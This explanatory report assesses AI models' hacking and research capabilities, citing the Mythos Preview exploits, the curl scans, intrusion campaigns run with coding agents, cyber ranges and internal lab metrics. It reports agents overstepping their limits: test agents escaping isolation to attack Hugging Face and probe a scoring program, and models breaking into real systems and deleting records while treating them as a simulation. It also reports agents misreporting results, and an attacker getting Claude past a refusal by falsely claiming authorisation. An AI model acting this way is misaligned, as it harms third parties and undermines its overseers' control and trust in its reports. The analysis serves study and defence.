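The clearest public case is a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit with no human help after the first request. The exploit gave complete control of an affected server to anyone who could reach it over the internet. An independent company had shown that the older model Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

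People may not need much expertise to direct Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

The model found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including some that an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans, it couldn't turn any of those remote flaws into a working attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. It had more success with attacks that require an ordinary account on the machine. From a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux, it picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of these exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

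For some web browsers, the model found and combined the flaws on its own, but Anthropic's staff then worked with it to make the attack more severe.

Outsiders can't easily check most of these claims. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities it had found, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly publish the details. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. Once the flaws are fixed, anyone can compare the full report with its fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had the report in April, but until then nobody can use the fingerprint to judge whether the flaw is real or serious. For now, the public FreeBSD case and the reviews by outside contractors, whom Anthropic paid, are better evidence.

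### Project Glasswing and the rise in recorded vulnerabilities

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of putting it on general sale. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. The programme produced many real-world results, but it was not a controlled experiment.

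Epoch AI reviewed public data in June 2026 and found strong evidence of a jump in exploit development. Its combined index of security benchmarks put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence on vulnerability discovery was weaker. No public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at the vulnerabilities organisations had recorded.

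Epoch AI counted vulnerabilities rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these figures to grow, because vulnerabilities take time to enter the public record.

Spending on the search rose at the same time, so the increase doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better at discovery. Some of the increase could have come from running older models more. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a certain flaw on each run, it has about a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 runs. A model half as good has the same chance within 2,000 runs. We therefore can't tell much about a model's ability from the number of flaws it found unless we also know how many runs it had, and nobody has published that for the 21 organisations.

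The companies in Project Glasswing were mostly impressed. According to Epoch AI's summary, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI cautions that these companies received free credits and are not neutral.

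The model has found no new classes of vulnerability, which fits the idea that it reads code very thoroughly and applies what people already know. That wouldn't make it less dangerous, because, as Carlini and colleagues note, most human experts also find and exploit familiar kinds of flaws.

The strongest challenge to the claim about discovery comes from AISLE, a startup with its own AI tool for finding vulnerabilities. According to Epoch AI, AISLE claims that even some small open models, which anyone can download, can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. If so, discovery may not require a model as good at coding as Mythos Preview, and attackers may have been able to find such flaws for some time.

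However, recognising a flaw that someone else has already found is much easier than finding one in a project with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. We would also need to know how often the small models flag safe code as vulnerable, since a model that flagged everything would recognise every flaw. The claim is about recognising flaws, so it doesn't affect the evidence on exploit development. AISLE also competes with Anthropic for this kind of work.

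Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This is partly because the model can try to exploit a suspected flaw, and a working exploit proves the flaw is real. Getting better at developing exploits therefore makes a model more useful for finding vulnerabilities, even if it spots no more flaws than before.

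The gap between models is also fairly small when they only need to cause a crash. Epoch AI cites a private Anthropic benchmark based on OSS-Fuzz, where Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, did so 61.5% of the time. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, reached 80%.

### What happened at curl

The best-documented case from outside the AI companies is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has over twenty billion installations, and people have tested and audited it for many years. Its lead developer described the project's first Mythos scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

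He never used the model himself. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, but his access was delayed, and someone else ran the scan and sent him a report. The model analysed about 178,000 lines of code, using helper agents to read files in parallel and no automated code-analysis tools. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Three others were false alarms about behaviour described in curl's documentation, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability.

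The lead developer concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found flaws of a more advanced kind than earlier tools had, including those from AISLE and Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security. Over the previous eight to ten months, those earlier tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities.

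He acknowledged that this comparison favours the earlier tools, because they went first and had more and easier bugs to find. He also said that one project couldn't show how well the model does elsewhere. In his view, all modern AI models are now good at finding security flaws, and much better than traditional code analysers. His evidence counts against a sudden jump in discovery in April 2026, but it supports the idea that this skill was already common among good coding models.

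Epoch AI took the result to suggest that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Even if so, other flaws remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 low, found by a community effort after the Mythos scan. One of them had been in curl since March 2001, so Mythos Preview's single scan in May missed it. It is unknown whether more scans with the same model would have caught it, and this is another case where the size of the search may matter as much as the skill of the model.

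The curl project joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects and sends its findings to the maintainers. The first email, in November 2026, reported 45 vulnerabilities, according to the lead developer's account in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. It judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The suggested fix for the remaining one would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

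The scanner therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were vulnerabilities. Finding a bug mostly requires understanding code. Deciding whether an attacker could gain anything from it takes security judgement, and the scanner did badly at that. The curl team had also recently tightened its criteria for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the other 36 might have qualified a year earlier. The lead developer did not know which model the service used, so the result can't be attributed to Mythos Preview in particular.

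The kind of flaw probably explains why the scanner had a low rate of confirmed vulnerabilities while Anthropic sent Firefox 112 correct reports. Anthropic's reports were about memory errors, which a tool can confirm automatically. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and its lead developer estimates that a programming language that prevents memory errors would have avoided only 14 of them. For most of the others, a person has to read the report and decide whether it is correct.

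Those 81 compare with the 188 that curl had published in its whole history up to May. People and AI tools found them together, so nobody can say how many are due to better models and how many to more people looking. The maintainers have to deal with them either way. Some of the scanner's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the reported bugs were still waiting when the lead developer wrote his account.

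## Intrusions carried out with AI coding agents

Stolen passwords or old, unpatched flaws are often enough to break into an organisation, so an attacker may not need a newly discovered flaw like those in curl. Much of an intrusion also happens after the attacker gets in. Since 2025, AI companies and security researchers have documented several campaigns in which attackers gave this work to coding agents.

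### Two campaigns in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

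A criminal gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. The agent then searched for ways into victims' systems, collected passwords, wrote malware and chose which data to take. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand.

Anthropic has described the human's part in two ways. According to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". A few months later, the company wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop". Both descriptions could be true if Claude did the work at every stage while a person directed it.

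The second quotation comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a more autonomous operation. Anthropic detected the operation in September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

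Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers built a program that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to many copies of Claude Code. People chose the targets, approved main steps such as moving from scouting to attack and using stolen passwords, and decided what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

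The 80 to 90% figure doesn't measure how difficult the agent's work was. An agent that runs thousands of routine scans does most of the work, even if the person makes all the important decisions in their ten minutes. It's also unclear whether the estimate includes the effort of building the attack program.

Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported having passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

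Outsiders could not check much of this account. The blog mbgsec (2025) criticized Anthropic for publishing no code samples, network records or other technical data that would allow an independent investigation. It also questioned why Chinese attackers would use Claude when they had plenty of Chinese models. They may just have wanted a better coding agent, but the lack of data is a serious problem because readers have to trust Anthropic on both the estimate of Claude's share and the attribution to China.

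### Campaigns in 2026

The evidence improved in 2026, when outside researchers recovered logs that attackers had left behind. The largest of these cases by records stolen was a breach of nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The startup Gambit Security investigated it. According to TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT to breach government agencies*, Claude Code wrote and ran about 75% of the remote commands. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to turn data from 305 internal servers into 2,597 reports.

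Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that a small group stole data including 195 million identities and tax records, while Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* attributes the attack to a lone hacker. Hackread also reports that 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. That is only about five commands per prompt, so the attacker seems to have steered the agent fairly closely.

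The security company CovertSwarm doubts that Claude found working passwords on its own. It suggests that the attacker already had them, that Claude guessed them from common patterns, or that Gambit's wording was imprecise marketing. Gambit had a reason to seek publicity, since the startup had come out of stealth a week earlier with $61 million in funding, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. But Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, so there is little doubt that the misuse happened.

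The clearest evidence of what an agent can do for an unskilled attacker comes from the full logs of more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attacker ran the agents on someone else's server, and the server's owner found them and gave the files to the research firm OALABS. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker often typed only vague requests such as "recon this". Claude then looked for weak points, wrote the exploit code and collected the data.

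The attacker breached at least 14 companies, though the logs contain no evidence that he made any money. He carelessly asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name. The logs are strong evidence that the agent supplied skill he lacked, but weaker evidence of how good the agent was, since the companies may have been easy to breach.

Gambit also studied a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code in six organisations in June 2026. At one victim, the operator asked Claude which databases mattered most, and Claude ranked them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026). In another intrusion, Claude refused to continue because nobody had confirmed that the attack was authorised. The operator opened a new session and claimed to have permission, and Claude complied.

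The agent also made clumsy mistakes. At an Australian energy utility, it edited a firewall's settings and the firewall became unreachable, which a defender would probably notice. Elsewhere, it left descriptions and labels that could have revealed the attack.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases from December 2025 to August 2026:

- A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and took mail records from at least eight. People mainly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions.
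- A Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic describes three successful breaches. The group's agents searched for new flaws around the clock, but people worked on the actual intrusions.
- Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the ShinyHunters collective took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.
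- A lone political activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw. He or she also took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from a campaign platform.

In most of the operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what to steal. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what a typical attacker achieves. Anthropic can also see what attackers do only with its own models.

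Anthropic found no use of Mythos-class models in any of these intrusions, so attackers could run large campaigns without the jump in exploit development that came with Mythos Preview. Many of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen login details, which can make a difficult exploit unnecessary.

A large number of victims doesn't show that an AI agent carried out the attacks. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an operation called Bissa scanner that made more than 900 successful exploits. Researchers who read its logs concluded that Claude had helped the operator understand and repair their own code, while a separate tool carried out the attacks. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes attackers who reached 429 website administration panels and took the records from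 four organisations, but those totals don't show what Claude Code contributed.

### Break-ins with no human attacker

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

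This is the strongest evidence that agents can carry out a large intrusion without a human attacker directing them. It is weaker evidence that agents would start hacking during unrelated work, because OpenAI had put these agents in a hacking test. No one had asked them to attack Hugging Face, however.

Anthropic has disclosed four smaller incidents, also during hacking tests. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, four Claude models gained access to real systems. Each run involved a single agent:

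- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

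The models completed difficult technical work but misjudged what kind of environment they were in. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. METR is investigating independently.

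Such incidents also seem to be rare, at least at Anthropic. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found only the same four.

### Tests on simulated networks

The result of a real campaign depends on both the attacker's skill and the victim's weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges keep those weaknesses constant by giving every model the same networks.

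In "The Last Ones", the 32-step range, the agent must copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, including scouting the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and analysing a program without its source code. The agent is a simple loop with security tools. The institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

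The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, which would take a human expert about six hours. These human times are rough, because this paper estimates that an expert would need 14 hours for the whole range, while the institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview estimated 20.

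The number of steps completed rose with the logarithm of the tokens used in each attempt, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. Suppose an agent completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 15 steps with 100 million. If the pattern continued, it would need a billion tokens to complete 20.

Increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with money but little skill can buy this improvement, though each further gain costs ten times as much as the last. A better model completes more steps of an attack with the same number of tokens.

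In May 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance.

These results show that a model can carry out a long attack without human guidance, but only under easy conditions. The ranges are small and have no active defenders, and the agent starts with access that a real attacker would have to obtain. The institute plans to add active defences to its tests.

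Attackers don't need a model that can do all this alone. In the Mexican campaign, which ended in February 2026, a person chose the targets, kept correcting the agent, and got into nine agencies. By then, none of the seven models in the institute's comparison had completed The Last Ones.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten professionals and several AI agents could find vulnerabilities in a university's working computer science network of about 8,000 machines. In ARTEMIS, the agent the researchers built, a supervising model hands tasks to helper agents and checks their findings before submitting them. The researchers scored each professional and agent on up to ten hours of work, giving more points for serious or technically difficult findings.

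| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, a simpler security agent, with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional penetration tester. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour but beat only half of the professionals, so the study doesn't show that an agent can match the best people at a third of the price. Claude Code found nothing because it refused the task.

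The agents often made different mistakes from the humans. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. It also missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found, because it struggled with a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load its page.

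Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each of them at least once, so they concluded that it had trouble recognising what to look for, not carrying out the attack. Koyalwar found nearly the opposite on practice websites, where agents usually identified the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. The setting may explain the difference, since an agent can more easily overlook a flaw among 8,000 machines than on one small website.

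The study is more realistic than a cyber range, but the university's defenders knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Typical penetration tests also last longer, one to two weeks, which might favour people, since the best human testers were more likely than ARTEMIS to build on an initial discovery. The same team built ARTEMIS and designed the scoring system, although the team's table also shows where the agent did badly.

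### Which parts were ordinary software work

Much of what the agents did in these intrusions would look normal in a software company. They read configuration files, wrote scripts, queried databases, repaired broken tools and documented their work. GTG-1002 relied mostly on standard open-source security tools and wrote its own code mainly to connect them to Claude. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out more for how they coordinate their agents than for their technical skill.

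Evading detection is also partly a programming task. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rewrote the malware until the products no longer did. The agents could work by trial and error because each attempt had a clear result. Hiding from an alert human defender is harder, since the defender may notice an intruder and give no sign of it. None of the controlled tests measured how well agents can hide from such a defender.

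Attackers often got in by buying or stealing passwords, or by tricking people into handing over access, rather than by solving a coding problem. Agents helped by building the fake websites and sending the messages, but the attack still depended on deceiving someone. People usually chose the targets, though the agents showed some ability to recognize what was valuable once they were inside.

The agents were weakest at judging their own situation. GTG-1002's agents reported passwords that didn't work, ARTEMIS mistook a failed login for a successful one, and Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation. Fei and colleagues' research agents similarly ignored problems they had found in their own work. More coding skill might have prevented ARTEMIS's mistake, but it probably wouldn't have helped Mythos 5, which had evidence that the internet was real but explained it away.

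ARTEMIS is the best evidence that intrusion and software work share something beyond writing code. Its designers took its task list, note-taking and summaries from existing coding agents so that it could work for hours without losing track. When both agents used GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 on the university network and CyAgent scored 19.4. On Cybench's short, self-contained tasks, they were nearly equal, at 48.6% and 45.9%. ARTEMIS also writes specialised instructions for its helpers, which may account for some of its lead. But Lin and colleagues say that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge to the model and mainly improves planning and execution, which a long research project also needs.

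## What coding agents can do in machine-learning research

Most tests of AI research agents measure research engineering, which a program can score, and compare the results with human performance. Research judgement has no comparable score, and the evidence on it comes mostly from small studies with human graders and from AI companies' records of their own work.

### Benchmarks of research engineering

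RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems under time limits. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on AI research tasks, the agents of 2024 and 2025 beat experts under short time limits but lost to them under long ones. This is probably because an agent can start testing changes within minutes, while a person has to read the code first but keeps having useful ideas for longer.

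Newer models do better against people who have plenty of time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises results that Anthropic and OpenAI published alongside Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On optimisation problems, the models generally outperformed people who had between 8 and 40 hours, but they had low success rates on complex debugging problems.

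The debugging result is a little surprising, because both models are among the best at hacking, and tracking down the cause of a crash is a large part of finding vulnerabilities. Research debugging may need knowledge that hacking doesn't, or the debugging problems may have been very hard.

MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes the standard conditions as 24 hours and one graphics processor. An agent's main score is the share of competitions in which its result would have earned a medal. The threshold for gold depends on how many teams entered, and among 1,000 teams, an agent would have to finish in the top 12.

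The best score on MLE-bench rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. *ScienceFlow* lists two later systems that reached about 65% in half the standard time. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports an agent that won medals in 17 of the benchmark's 22 least complex competitions, known as MLE-bench Lite. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not a frontier model, and carried lessons over from one competition to the next.

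Small differences between the leading systems mean little, because medals are a noisy measure. In *MLE-World* (2026), one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% against 5.9%), but the second agent submitted valid solutions far more often and ranked about 10 percentile points higher on average. There were so few attempts that the difference in golds was only three submissions. Teams also run the benchmark under different conventions, so *Praxist* (2026) keeps its results separate from the public leaderboard.

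The rise from 17% to 64% is too large to be noise, but better models account for only part of it. Developers also improved the programs around the models, and these programs now plan, run several solutions in parallel and keep notes. The competitions are public, so newer models may also have been trained on winning solutions. The benchmark's plagiarism detector would catch copied code more easily than a borrowed idea written in new code.

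Researchers also test whether agents can reproduce published work. In CORE-Bench, the agent gets a paper's code and data and has to rerun the analysis. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, and that the benchmark's maintainers declared it solved. According to *NatureBench* (2026), PaperBench requires the agent to start from scratch and rebuild papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its scoring rubrics draw on input from the papers' authors.

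An agent that replicates a paper's results must make many small decisions that the paper leaves out, such as how to prepare the data. But the original researchers have already chosen the question, designed the experiments and found something worth publishing. A good score on either benchmark is therefore mainly evidence of research engineering skill, and only a little of judgement.

### Anthropic's training-code task

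Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an engineering test that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

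Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a measure of real-world training gains, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers at AI companies have usually removed the obvious waste from the code they use for their largest models. Cunningham and colleagues note, for example, that processor code already running at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

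The human figure also reflects at most one working day of effort, and someone with a month might get well past 4. The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same task. In less than a year, Claude went from slightly below the human reference point to far above it.

Mythos Preview also had the big jump in exploit development. The same-time claim predicts this, at least for research engineering, but so does the rival explanation, because a program can score both tasks.

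### What AI companies report about their own work

Benchmarks leave out much of researchers' daily work, so the companies' internal figures are useful despite their flaws. The main figures, which each company produced by measuring itself, come from *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

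| Claim | What counts | How the company measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Lines added to the company's production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | Tracking of who or what wrote each line |
| Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026 | Sessions where Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction | A Claude model judged each session |
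| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 | Work where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises | Anthropic's models rated internal work records |
| OpenAI has an automated "research intern" as of September 2026 | A system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI's own measurements |

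Claude's share of Anthropic's production code was in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. The 80% figure may slightly understate Claude's share, because the tracking has gaps and automatic tools, rather than people, wrote some of the remaining lines. But it covers all of the company's production software, including plenty of code unrelated to research.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years,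 but that doesn't mean the fixes advanced AI research by four years.

Other cases are closer to research engineering. After a routine upgrade, tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic began to crash. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days. Anthropic chose the example, but the problem was real and urgent, and nobody had designed it for an AI to solve.

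The 26% figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at level 3 does large parts of a task under close direction, while AI at level 4 "leads". Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026. By August, more than 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or above, but none had reached level 5, where the AI would also have to find the problem and decide what to do about it.

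A person may choose every task that Claude leads, so a rise from under 1% to 26% could happen without any gain in research judgement. The figure doesn't measure speed either, since research would go no faster if people spent as long checking Claude's work as they used to spend doing it.

OpenAI's claim to have a research intern depends on how much human direction the definition allows. In the previous six months, a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Longer tasks probably needed more help, since OpenAI says the need for steering rises with complexity. The definition requires human direction, so this doesn't contradict it, but the system is more like an intern whose supervisor checks in repeatedly than one who works alone for three days.

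OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. If the uncertain sessions failed more often than the rest, the published success rates are too high.

The same document gives a rough picture of what the agents do. In January 2026 they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they also did much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments, and one team had stopped holding help sessions because so few researchers came. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' output when measured in words, but this may understate its importance because a one-paragraph plan can change the direction of a whole project.

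The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that it had much more computing power by then, so agents may not be the main cause.

A company may be unable to use its best research model freely because the model is also good at hacking. OpenAI says it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments in August 2026, after early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the processors allocated to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up most of the spare capacity.

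In July, OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page safety document for the release doesn't mention this contribution. Outsiders therefore have little to check, though the claim may still be true.

### Research questions without a score

An Anthropic project from April 2026 falls between engineering and open-ended research. The researchers studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between a floor, the weak supervisor's performance alone, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

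Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared findings with one another.

Designing experiments takes some judgement, so this is better evidence of it than the training-code task. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents could test each idea against a numerical score. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as two people would in a 40-hour week. The result did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses, and finding out whether a result will hold outside its original setting is a large part of research judgement.

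The two unpublished research questions that Kirgis and colleagues used had no such score. One was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents handled the engineering, including hundreds of hours of work on graphics processors, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers, grading them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

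The agents proposed early hypotheses that resembled the original researchers' first ideas, and they wrote literature reviews that impressed both graders. They were much worse at interpreting their experimental results.

The agent studying personas planned to compare three methods over about two days. It saw some positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on tables tested a few possible warning signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed. One of the original researchers called that conclusion "a huge leap".

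AI reviewers gave the agents many of the same objections that the human experts raised, such as the use of hand-picked examples. But the reviewers listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the study. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

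Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and they supplied code to reproduce every result. This makes the failures easier to attribute to poor judgement. Better coding skill would not have led the persona agent to return to its other two methods.

The coauthors disagree about what the agents lacked. Some say it was creativity, some say good judgement, and others say the ability to abandon an early conclusion. This matters for predicting progress because a developer might fix the last problem with a better program around the model, while a lack of creativity could be much harder to fix.

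Newer models may do better, and the team plans to repeat the study on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Before the runs, the median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that would earn at least a weak acceptance.

Some AI-written papers have passed human review. An agent called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop at the ICLR 2025 conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The company Intology reported that the main ACL 2025 conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript.

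Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence. In two experiments, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. Still, even with the two rejections, two acceptances show that agents can sometimes produce work that reviewers take for competent research.

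Anthropic has tried to measure judgement one decision at a time. It reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the first model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

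Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so these scores don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

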